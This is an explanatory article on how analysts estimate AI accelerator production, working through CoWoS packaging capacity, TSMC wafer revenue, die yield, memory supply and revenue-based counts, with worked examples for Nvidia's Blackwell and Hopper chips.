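# How analysts estimate AI accelerator production from wafers, packaging, costs and revenue

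## What is counted, and how an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same kind of work. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, about half of them Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

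That 20 million is an estimate, because the companies mostly report revenue rather than how many chips they make. Nvidia (2026), for instance, announced data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from figures like that one or from evidence about the factories.

Governments and forecasters both want to know how many AI accelerators exist. Computing power is one of the main inputs to building and running AI systems, so forecasts of AI progress usually assume a number of accelerators and a rate of growth. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the effect of those controls is hard to judge without knowing how many such chips there are. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, began publishing a database of AI chip sales because, according to its *Introducing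 the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, public data on computing capacity could be "fragmented and incomplete".

### From blank wafer to running server

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble and test the final products. TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI accelerators, whoever designed them.

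Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, first sold in late 2024, start as wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. TSMC builds up transistors on each wafer layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. A finished wafer holds dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Testing the dies and sawing them apart takes another one to four weeks.

Yield is the share of dies that work. Whether a die with defects counts as working depends on its design. *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), explains that an Nvidia die consists of many small compute units, so Nvidia can switch off the bad ones and still sell the die. A TPU has fewer and much larger cores, which leaves Google less room to do the same. Two chip designs of equal size made on the same production line can therefore have different yields.

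TSMC makes the logic dies, and memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertically wired stacks of memory dies, 12 high in the later Blackwells. TSMC then joins logic and memory using a process called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). It places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a second kind of wafer, which carries the fine wiring between them and is later divided into separate packages. A film that Nvidia showed in October 2025, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October*, gives 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks per wafer. At two dies per accelerator, that makes 16 packages with eight stacks each, matching the number of stacks Patel and colleagues give for the B300, the later version of Blackwell.

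Analysts quote both logic capacity and packaging capacity in "wafers", so the two are easy to confuse. Packaging also has its own yield. When a package fails in CoWoS, its good dies and memory are lost too, which raises the number of dies and memory stacks needed for each finished accelerator.

After a final test, the package goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. Most Blackwells end up in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 of them. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the rest. In those cases, Nvidia's sale can come before the machine is finished.

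Epoch AI's dataset on chip components matches the chips sold in one quarter with the parts used in an earlier one. To do this, Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished (plausible range 8 to 14 weeks) and about eight weeks after packaging starts (6 to 10 weeks). These are rounded assumptions, and Epoch AI's FAQ for the same dataset gives 12 weeks for logic. None of these figures includes the time TSMC takes to process the wafer.

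A quarter has 13 weeks, so if sales are spread evenly, a ten-week delay puts 10/13, or about 77%, of the logic wafers in the quarter before the sale. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI uses a rougher split of two-thirds and one-third.

Some companies have accelerators designed for their own use, often with a partner. These custom chips are made in the same factories as other accelerators but are bought and sold differently. Google designs the architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom, a large American chip company, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which calls such products XPUs. Amazon's Trainium is designed by its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from the design firms Marvell and Alchip. TPU sales are therefore recorded in Broadcom's accounts, mixed with its other business, and unsold TPUs do not appear in Google's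 inventories.

### Produced, shipped, sold, deployed

The number of accelerators at any moment depends on which stage is counted. A chip is *produced* when it passes its final test, *shipped* when it leaves the maker, *sold* in the accounting sense when the maker books the revenue, and *deployed* when it runs in a data centre. Shipping and booking usually happen close together, and analysts often treat them as one event, but the gaps between the other stages can be long.

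The clearest cases of chips that were produced but not sold come from export controls. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation that the company had weakened to meet earlier rules. Epoch AI estimates that this left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s it could not sell. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s, another Hopper model, in stock at the end of 2025. Because all of these chips had used wafers, memory and packaging capacity, a count based on factory output would include them, unlike a count based on revenue.

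Growth creates a second gap, even when every chip is sold. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 volumes grew about 17% a quarter during 2025. At that rate, with eight weeks between packaging and sale, about 10% more chips enter packaging in a quarter than are sold in it. Two correct estimates could therefore differ by about 10% if one counts chips entering packaging and the other counts chips sold.

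Deployment is the last step, and outsiders know least about its timing. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, a blog post on Nvidia's annual conference, notes that Microsoft had its first rack of GB200s (Blackwells paired with Nvidia's own processors) running in October 2024. OpenAI released its first model trained even partly on such racks in December 2025. Lockwood infers that a new generation takes about a year to start earning money. Installation probably takes less time than that, because the interval also includes training the model, and the same racks could have been serving customers in the meantime. Still, the delay suggests that last quarter's sales may not match this quarter's usable computing power.

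Companies do not always make clear which stage they mean. In February 2026 Amazon said it had "landed" more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI notes in the methodology of its sales database that this could mean delivered or operational. In the database, Epoch AI aims to count chips that customers have received and could install, whether or not they have been switched on.

### Dies, packages and computing power

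GPU counts can also be confusing because they may refer to dies or to packages. At the October 2025 event, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, and added that each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package". He was counting dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million GPUs in the ordinary sense of a package that a customer can buy and install.

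Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, reported that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, a figure that counts the two dies in each package separately. Multiplying this figure by the computing power on a Blackwell data sheet, which describes the whole package, would give twice the true total. Counting dies also distorts comparisons between generations. Huang compared 4 million Hopper GPUs, which have one die each, with an expected 20 million Blackwell GPUs and early GPUs from the next generation, Rubin. That is a fivefold increase in dies but a 2.5-fold increase in packages.

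One reason to count dies is that a Blackwell package has about twice as many transistors as a Hopper package. Nvidia, however, has not counted consistently. Patel and colleagues reported in March 2025 that Nvidia would count dies from Rubin onwards, so a rack with 72 Rubin packages would be called NVL144. By January 2026, Nvidia was calling its Rubin rack the NVL72 (Nvidia, 2026). From here on, one accelerator means one finished package unless the text says otherwise.

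Packages differ enormously in power, however, and for many purposes the total computing power matters more than the number of chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia model that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI defines it by the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. If $N_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ and $r_i$ is the peak rate of one such chip, the total in H100-equivalents is

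$$H = \sum_i N_i \, \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

The seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounts for half of the accelerators shipped by late 2025 but more than 66% of their total computing power.

The definition includes the word "dense" because Nvidia's headline speeds assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips two out of every four values. According to Patel and colleagues, no one uses this mode. For 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's dense rate is about 989 trillion operations a second, and its headline rate is about 1,979 trillion. An analyst who compared one chip's dense figure with another's sparse figure would get the ratio between them wrong by a factor of two.

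Even a careful conversion to this unit leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, both of which affect its real speed. Epoch AI has since built an index that accounts for both when chips are running models rather than training them. In a November 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

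### Who makes the estimates

Bank analysts at firms such as Morgan Stanley, JP Morgan and HSBC estimate chip volumes for investors. SemiAnalysis, TrendForce and Omdia sell their estimates, which most outsiders see in the trade press. Few of these firms publish their methods. Epoch AI could not explain why JP Morgan's figures for Broadcom's packaging demand were higher than its own for TPUs, because the bank's method is not public. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an early account of Epoch AI's methods, notes that SemiAnalysis has published the relative growth of Trainium production but not the absolute volumes. The main exception is Epoch AI, which publishes its assumptions and much of its code. Where possible, it also gives a 90% interval, the range it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most of these intervals run from about two-thirds of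 the central figure to about 1.5 times it. But Epoch AI's inputs include prices and capacities from the same banks and research firms, so agreement between its totals and theirs is only partly independent evidence.

### Three routes to a number

Nearly every estimate comes down to one of a few short formulas. The simplest starts from *capacity*. The number of accelerators $N$ equals the number of CoWoS wafers $W$, times the packages per wafer $P$, times the packaging yield $y_p$:

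$$N = W \times P \times y_p$$

With the 16 packages per wafer implied by Nvidia's film and an illustrative yield of 95%, a thousand wafers give 15,200 Blackwells. The same reasoning works one step earlier. If $L$ is the number of logic wafers, $D$ the number of dies that fit on each, $y_d$ the die yield and $k$ the number of dies in a package, then

$$N = \frac{L \times D \times y_d \times y_p}{k}$$

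A count from memory divides the supply of HBM by the amount in each package, again allowing for packaging losses.

The second route starts from *revenue*. Take a vendor's revenue $R$, estimate the share $s$ that comes from the chip in question, and divide by the average selling price $p$, which is the revenue from that chip per unit sold:

$$N = \frac{s \times R}{p}$$

Revenue can be a loose check on estimates of chip sales. In an early public example, Omdia estimated that Nvidia had sold 500,000 H100s in one quarter of 2023. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* (2023) checked the figure against prices of $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, which imply sales of $10 billion to $20 billion, and found that Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $14.5 billion fell near the middle of that range. But the same revenue and prices are consistent with anything from about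 360,000 to 725,000 chips, and data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment and other processors.

The third route uses *cost*, and serves where no one knows the price. Analysts add up a bill of materials $c$, the sum of what a chip's parts and assembly cost its maker. If the maker earns a gross margin $m$, the price is $c/(1-m)$, and a customer who spends $S$ on the chip receives

$$N = \frac{S \times (1-m)}{c}$$

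A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin, so $1 billion of revenue represents 400,000 chips. At a 50% margin, the price is $2,000 and the same revenue represents 500,000. Estimates based on unsold stock don't depend on the margin, because accounting rules require companies to value inventory at what it cost to make. If $I$ is the value of the inventory, $g$ is the share of that value in finished accelerators, and $c$ is the cost of making one, then the number of finished accelerators in stock is $N = gI/c$.

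## Counting from advanced packaging capacity

Analysts who estimate accelerator production from manufacturing capacity usually start with CoWoS packaging, because almost every leading accelerator uses it and, until recently, few other products did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. The methodology of Epoch AI's components dataset gives slightly lower shares of about 87% and 10%. Apple probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3 nm family than the four accelerator designers combined. Additional CoWoS wafers therefore almost certainly meant more accelerators, which wasn't true of additional logic wafers because they could have been used for phones.

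CoWoS was also scarce. When packaging is the bottleneck, packaging lines run full, so capacity is a good guide to output. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity quickly, and their use fell to between 83% and 86%, so capacity is a better guide to output for early 2025 than for the rest of that year. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

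For a single customer, the capacity formula also needs that customer's share of the wafers. If packagers process $C$ CoWoS wafers for all customers in a year and the customer's share is $a$, then, with $P$ packages per wafer and packaging yield $y_p$ as before,

$$N = C \times a \times P \times y_p$$

Outsiders can work out $P$ from the dimensions of the chips. For $C$ and $a$ they depend mostly on banks and research firms with contacts in the supply chain.

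### Packages per wafer

An interposer is the piece of the CoWoS wafer that ends up in each package. Its size determines how many packages fit on a wafer. Epoch AI estimates this size by laying out the logic dies and adding an 11 × 11 mm square for each memory stack. It then counts how many interposers fit on a 300 mm disc, leaving out a strip around the edge.

The H100 has one logic die of 814 mm² and six positions for memory stacks, according to SemiAnalysis. In the common 80 GB version, five positions hold working stacks and the sixth holds blank silicon for support, which takes up as much room as a stack. Together the die and the six positions cover about 1,540 mm².

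A Blackwell package is much larger, with two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Each die is close to the largest a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). At 850 mm² per die, the dies and memory cover about 2,670 mm², or 73% more than in the H100.

The interposer has to be somewhat larger than the parts on top of it. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors* gives TSMC's upper limit for interposer area as 2,831 mm² and names the B200 among the products that need this capability. Dividing the wafer's area by 2,831 mm² gives 25 packages, which is too many because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a circular wafer. If the interposer is square, each side is about 53 mm. Rows of three, five, five and three then fit on the wafer, because the outermost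 corners are 143 mm from the centre and the usable area extends to 147 mm. That makes 16 packages, the same number as in Nvidia's film.

In *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note, Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026) assume lower figures of 14 packages per wafer for the B300 and 27 for the H200. The H200 has the same die size and number of memory positions as the H100, so 27 should be about right for the H100 too. One wafer therefore holds between 52% and 59% as many Blackwells as H100s. The difference between 14 and 16 may be an allowance for packaging losses, since Chan and colleagues multiply wafers by packages without applying a separate yield.

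For Rubin they assume only eight packages per wafer, even though their table gives it two large dies and eight memory stacks, like the B300. An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast implies about the same number. GMT8 Press reported that the bank expected 510,000 wafers to produce about 5.4 million Nvidia chips in 2026, of which 2.4 million would be Rubins. If the other 3 million were Blackwells at 14 per wafer, they would need 214,000 wafers. That leaves 296,000 for the Rubins, or about eight chips per wafer. An analyst who used Blackwell's 16 per wafer for Rubin would count about twice as many Rubins as Morgan Stanley does.

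### How much capacity there is

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. On its October 2025 earnings call, management declined to give numbers for 2026, according to a summary by VectorShift. In May 2026, however, the company forecast that capacity would grow by more than 80% a year on average between 2022 and 2027, as reported in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

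Many estimates trace back to a series of capacity figures in Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. Nenni posted it on the industry site SemiWiki around the end of 2024, drawing on the newsletter SEMI VISION. Epoch AI bases its own supply estimates on these figures. The table compares them with those in Chan and colleagues' note, which also cover packagers other than TSMC.

| Year-end | SemiWiki series (wafers a month) | Morgan Stanley, TSMC only | Morgan Stanley, other packagers |
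|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 23,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 |

Nenni marked the 2025 and 2026 figures as estimates, and the 2026 figure now looks too low. In March, Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000 wafers a month. In June, TrendForce relayed a range of 120,000 to 140,000. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000, a reasonable central figure.

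TSMC's growth rate of 80% a year allows a rough check. At that rate, Morgan Stanley's figure of 10,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022 would grow to about 189,000 at the end of 2027. Chan and colleagues forecast 165,000 for that date. A month later the bank expected 200,000 a month in 2027, according to Mujtaba (2026) in *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs With 6.75M Units*. The check is weak because the starting point is an estimate. If the true figure for 2022 was 8,700, the same growth rate would match the lower forecast.

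### A worked example: Nvidia in 2025

The capacity figures are monthly rates at the end of each year, so the first step is to turn them into an annual total. The midpoints of the SemiWiki ranges are 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity rose in a straight line, it averaged 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for 2025. The common shortcut of multiplying the year-end rate by 12 gives 840,000, which is 30% too many because it treats equipment that TSMC installed in December as if it had run since January.

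The next step is to estimate Nvidia's share of advanced packaging capacity. Chan and colleagues put it at 62% for 2025, close to the 63% in Nenni's post. Epoch AI's figure is 58.5%, but Epoch derives it from its own estimates of chip sales, so a count based on it would not be independent of those estimates. The table uses 62%, with 16 packages per wafer and an illustrative packaging yield of 95%.

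| Step | Average capacity | Year-end rate × 12 |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers, all customers | 645,000 | 840,000 |
| Nvidia's wafers, at 62% | 400,000 | 521,000 |
| Packages, at 16 per wafer | 6.4 million | 8.3 million |
| Working packages, at 95% yield | 6.1 million | 7.9 million |

The shortcut overcounts accelerators by 1.8 million. The 400,000 wafers in the first column fall between Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia (377,000) and Morgan Stanley's (425,000).

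Both columns assume that Nvidia made only Blackwells in 2025, but it was still making Hoppers, and more of those fit on a wafer. If Hoppers took 15% of the wafers at 27 per wafer, the average would rise to 17.65 packages per wafer and the total to 6.7 million, or 8.7 million with the shortcut. These totals are for chips packaged in 2025. Chips sold in 2025 came from wafers that went into packaging about eight weeks earlier, when capacity was lower. Epoch AI puts the supply of those wafers at 580,000 to 625,000, which lowers the 6.7 million to about 6.3 million.

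Of the inputs, packaging yield affects the count least. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95% to 99% for the older form of CoWoS and somewhat less for Blackwell's, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that yields had passed 98% by May 2026. Raising yield from 95% to 98% adds only 3% to the count, while raising packages per wafer from 14 to 17.65 adds 26%. Taking the lowest plausible value for every input gives about 4.7 million packages, and taking the highest gives about 7.5 million. The true uncertainty is probably narrower, since the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

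### Rival allocations for 2026

Analysts disagree about how many CoWoS wafers Nvidia will get in 2026. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected 595,000 out of a world total of 1 million, with TSMC packaging 510,000 of them, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, later reported that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000, which Zuhair describes as more than half of TSMC's capacity in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Chan and colleagues put the figure at 875,000 in May 2026. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, published by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, cites a different Morgan Stanley forecast of 780,000.

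Dividing each figure by Nvidia's share gives the total capacity it implies. DigiTimes' figure comes without an exact share, so the table assumes 60%.

| Estimate | Nvidia's wafers | Nvidia's share | Implied total for the year | Average a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, July 2025 (SemiMedia) | 595,000 | 60% | 1.00 million | 83,000 |
| DigiTimes (Zuhair) | 800,000–850,000 | 60% (assumed) | 1.33–1.42 million | 111,000–118,000 |
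| Morgan Stanley, May 2026 (Chan and colleagues) | 875,000 | 59% | 1.48 million | 123,000 |
| Morgan Stanley (华尔街见闻) | 780,000 | 56% | 1.38 million | 115,000 |

These totals are hard to reconcile with TSMC's capacity alone. If TSMC expands from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, it can package about 1.2 million wafers in 2026. DigiTimes' figure would then give Nvidia 67% to 71% of TSMC's output. For Nvidia's share to be only 60%, TSMC would have to finish the year at 152,000 to 166,000 wafers a month, more than any 2026 estimate cited here.

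DigiTimes' figure most likely includes work at other packagers. Chan and colleagues assign 680,000 of Nvidia's wafers to TSMC and 165,000 to other companies. The sum, 845,000, is within DigiTimes' range, but it is 30,000 less than the Nvidia total of 875,000 listed in the same table. If so, DigiTimes and Morgan Stanley roughly agree, and their figures appear to conflict because they count different packagers' wafers.

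Estimates for past years are closer together. For Nvidia in 2024, Morgan Stanley estimates 200,000 wafers, JP Morgan 192,000 and Epoch AI 187,000. For AMD in 2025, their estimates are 60,000, 52,000 and 55,000, in the same order. The agreement is encouraging, though the estimates may not be fully independent.

### What weakens the method

CoWoS comes in several forms, and production lines for one cannot simply switch to another. CoWoS-S has an interposer made from a single piece of silicon, and Nvidia used it for its Hopper chips. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia adopted with Blackwell, replaces the large piece of silicon with small silicon bridges set into a cheaper material. CoWoS-R has no silicon in its interposer. An analyst who looks only at total CoWoS capacity can therefore miss a shortage of one form and spare capacity in another. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S stock built up in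 mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

The split also affects the count, because it determines how many packages each wafer holds. Chan and colleagues estimate TSMC's 2025 output for Nvidia at 390,000 wafers, all of them CoWoS-L. But they also put TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity at 6,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 40,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily between those dates, it would total only 276,000 wafers for the year. Either TSMC added most of the capacity early in 2025, or some of Nvidia's wafers were CoWoS-S and carried Hoppers.

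There is some reason to think the second explanation is right. Chan and colleagues assign Nvidia only 20,000 CoWoS-S wafers in 2025, all at Amkor, an American packaging company. At 27 packages per wafer, those would make 540,000 Hoppers, fewer than the 700,000 unsold H200s that Reuters reported at the end of the year. Every 100,000 wafers that carried Hoppers instead of Blackwells would add about 1.1 million packages to the count.

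#### Other packagers and Intel

TSMC is no longer the only supplier of this kind of packaging. Chan and colleagues expect Amkor, the Taiwanese company ASE and others to have capacity for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with TSMC's 120,000. DIGITIMES estimated that about 8% of high-end accelerators would use these CoWoS-like alternatives in 2025. Dividing Nvidia's wafers at all packagers by TSMC's capacity alone will overstate Nvidia's share. Leaving out the other packagers will miss part of Nvidia's output, which would be nearly a fifth in 2026.

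Intel offers a rival process called EMIB, which also joins dies with small silicon bridges. An accelerator packaged with EMIB uses no CoWoS wafer, so a CoWoS count misses it. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, summarised in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), an analyst asked whether such competition would hurt the company's wafer business. Management replied that packaging was still in short supply and that competing packagers could help TSMC sell more logic wafers. If so, EMIB could increase global accelerator production without any change in CoWoS capacity.

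#### Bookings

Most published allocations are bookings or forecasts, and customers change their minds. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley reported that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because of weaker demand. Wccftech said this would let Nvidia convert that capacity to CoWoS-L. Smaller customers' figures can change a lot. Between two editions of its 2026 forecast, Morgan Stanley cut Marvell's wafers from 37,000 to 17,000 and raised AMD's from 110,000 to 130,000. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was still adjusting its allocations in the third quarter of 2026.

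Adding up the highest booking reported for each customer would probably give more wafers than TSMC and its rivals could process. Even a firm booking is a poor guide to timing, since a customer can use the wafers late in the year and sell the chips the next year.

#### Server processors

CoWoS is a useful starting point mainly because nearly all of it went into accelerators, but that is becoming less true. Nvidia and AMD have begun to use CoWoS or similar processes to package their general-purpose server processors (CPUs), Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice. Demand for CPUs has risen with the spread of AI agents, which run a lot of ordinary software alongside the AI model.

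In Chan and colleagues' figures for 2026, Nvidia uses 875,000 wafers, of which 90,000 go to Vera CPUs and 60,000 to a category that includes network switches. The remaining 725,000 make about 9.6 million GPUs: 5.5 million B300s, 2.1 million Rubins and 2.0 million H200s. Multiplying all 875,000 wafers by Blackwell's 16 GPUs per wafer would give 14 million, which is 46% too many. The wafers not used for GPUs account for about 2.4 million of the excess, and Rubin's larger package accounts for about 2.1 million. The errors for the B300 and the H200 nearly cancel out.

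Morgan Stanley expects the shift to go further in 2027, with demand for processors raising AMD's use of CoWoS and reducing Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives analysts' estimates that AMD's wafers would rise from 130,000 in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027, and the wafers used for Venice from 50,000 to 270,000. About half of AMD's CoWoS wafers would then contain no accelerators. The total would quadruple, but the wafers left for accelerators and other products would grow only from 80,000 to 260,000.

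Mujtaba reported that Nvidia's CoWoS-L capacity would reach about 910,000 "units" in 2027, but these are wafers, each of which holds several GPUs. The forecast cited by 华尔街见闻 gives Nvidia 1.2 million wafers in total, so about a quarter would go to products other than its main GPUs. Morgan Stanley expects 5.75 million Vera CPUs that year, which would take 250,000 wafers at the 23 CPUs per wafer that Chan and colleagues assume.

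Vera and Venice together would then use about 520,000 of the 2.68 million CoWoS wafers forecast for 2027, or 19%, compared with 9% in 2026. New capacity also no longer clearly means more accelerators. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its forecast of TSMC's end-2026 capacity from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, citing demand for server CPUs.

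## Counting from wafers, die yield and memory supply

Besides packaging, every accelerator needs logic dies and HBM, and the supply of each sets an upper limit on production. Analysts derive these limits mostly from the published accounts of TSMC and the memory makers, so the limits are a useful check on counts that start from packaging capacity.

### Wafer output from TSMC's revenue

TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, up from 12.9 million in 2024 (TSMC, 2026). It publishes only this total, which covers everything from car chips to phone processors and is not split by process node (the generation of manufacturing technology). Hopper and Blackwell dies come from TSMC's 5 nm family, which includes the processes it markets as 4 nm, while the newest accelerators use the 3 nm family.

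Revenue is split by node, however. In the last quarter of 2025, 3 nm brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts that at $8.01 billion and assumes an average price of $20,000 per wafer:

$$\frac{\$8.01\ \text{billion}}{\$20{,}000} \approx 400{,}000 \text{ wafers}$$

Applying the 28% to TSMC's total revenue of $33.7 billion, which also includes packaging and other services, would give 472,000 wafers, 18% too many. TSMC shipped 3.96 million wafers of all kinds that quarter, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), so 3 nm made up about a tenth of them.

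The wafer price is the least certain input, because TSMC does not publish what each customer pays. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3 nm wafer between $17,000 and $22,000, which gives 471,000 wafers at the low price and 364,000 at the high price. The last column of the table shows the price at which the wafer count would match SemiAnalysis's estimates of 3 nm shipments.

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI (wafers) | SemiAnalysis (wafers) | Epoch AI higher by | Price that would match |
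|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Q2 | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Q3 | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Q4 | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suggests that the gap comes from using one price all year. The true average price varies as customers switch between versions of 3 nm and as contracts change. If TSMC earned $22,700 per wafer in the first quarter, dividing revenue by $20,000 would overstate the number of wafers by 13%. But $22,700 is above Epoch AI's price range, so SemiAnalysis may also have counted slightly too few wafers. Over the whole year, the two totals, 1.28 million and 1.19 million, differ by only 8%.

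A fixed wafer price also goes out of date. TSMC's revenue in dollars grew 35.9% in 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), while wafer shipments grew about 16%. Revenue per wafer therefore rose about 17%, partly because customers moved to more expensive nodes. heise's *Chip manufacturing* also reports rising chip prices.

The problem looks worse in the third quarter of 2026, when TSMC's total revenue was $46.7 billion and 3 nm made up 33% of wafer revenue (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). If wafers still bring in about 85% of the total, 3 nm revenue was about $13.1 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that would be about 655,000 wafers, over 60% more than in the fourth quarter of 2025. TSMC was short of factory space for 3 nm throughout this period, and its gross margin rose four percentage points, so part of the apparent increase probably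 came from higher prices.

To get a worldwide figure, Epoch AI divides its TSMC figure by TSMC's share of advanced capacity, which it takes to be 90% (range 85% to 95%).

### From wafers to chips

To turn logic wafers into accelerators, analysts also need the dies per wafer and the die yield. The dies per wafer can come from geometry. For a wafer of diameter $d$ and a die of area $A$, a common approximation is

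$$D \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where the second term allows for incomplete dies around the edge. An H100 die has an area of about 814 mm², so a 300 mm wafer holds about 87 − 23, or roughly 63 after rounding down. Leaving out a 3 mm strip at the edge, as Epoch AI does, lowers the figure to about 60.

Die yield is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50% to 85% for advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. The table applies this range to 1,000 wafers of H100 dies, using 63 dies per wafer and an illustrative packaging yield of 95%.

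| | 50% die yield | 85% die yield |
|---|---|---|
| Dies before testing | 63,000 | 63,000 |
| Working dies | 31,500 | 53,600 |
| Finished H100s | 29,900 | 50,900 |

The higher yield gives 70% more chips from the same wafers. Blackwell's dies are slightly larger, so about 60 fit on a wafer, and each package needs two of them. At that rate, 1,000 wafers would make 14,300 Blackwells at the lower yield and 24,200 at the higher one.

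Large dies do worse because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random with density $D_0$, the share of dies with no defects at all is

$$y = e^{-A D_0}$$

At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of 100 mm² phone processors would have no defects, compared with 44% of H100 dies.

Nvidia can sell dies with defects by switching off the bad compute units, as Patel and colleagues explained. The full H100 design has 144 of these units, but the main version uses only 132, so Nvidia can sell a die with a few bad units as the same product as a perfect one. Dies with more bad units can go into a slower version that needs only 114.

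A defect still ruins the die if it falls in a part with no spare. Suppose half of the H100's area has spares and can tolerate defects. Then only defects in the other half matter, and the yield at the same defect density rises from 44% to 67%. An analyst who knew TSMC's exact defect density but ignored the spares would count a third too few chips. The error would be smaller for a chip like the TPU, which has fewer and larger cores.

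### A loose limit in 2025

Even with an exact yield figure, logic wafers would have been a poor guide to accelerator production in 2025, because most wafers from TSMC's 5 nm family went into other products. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.17 million of these wafers that year. If all of them had been used for Blackwell dies, TSMC could have made between 31 million and 53 million Blackwells, depending on yield. The packaging estimate for all of Nvidia's accelerators was about 6.7 million.

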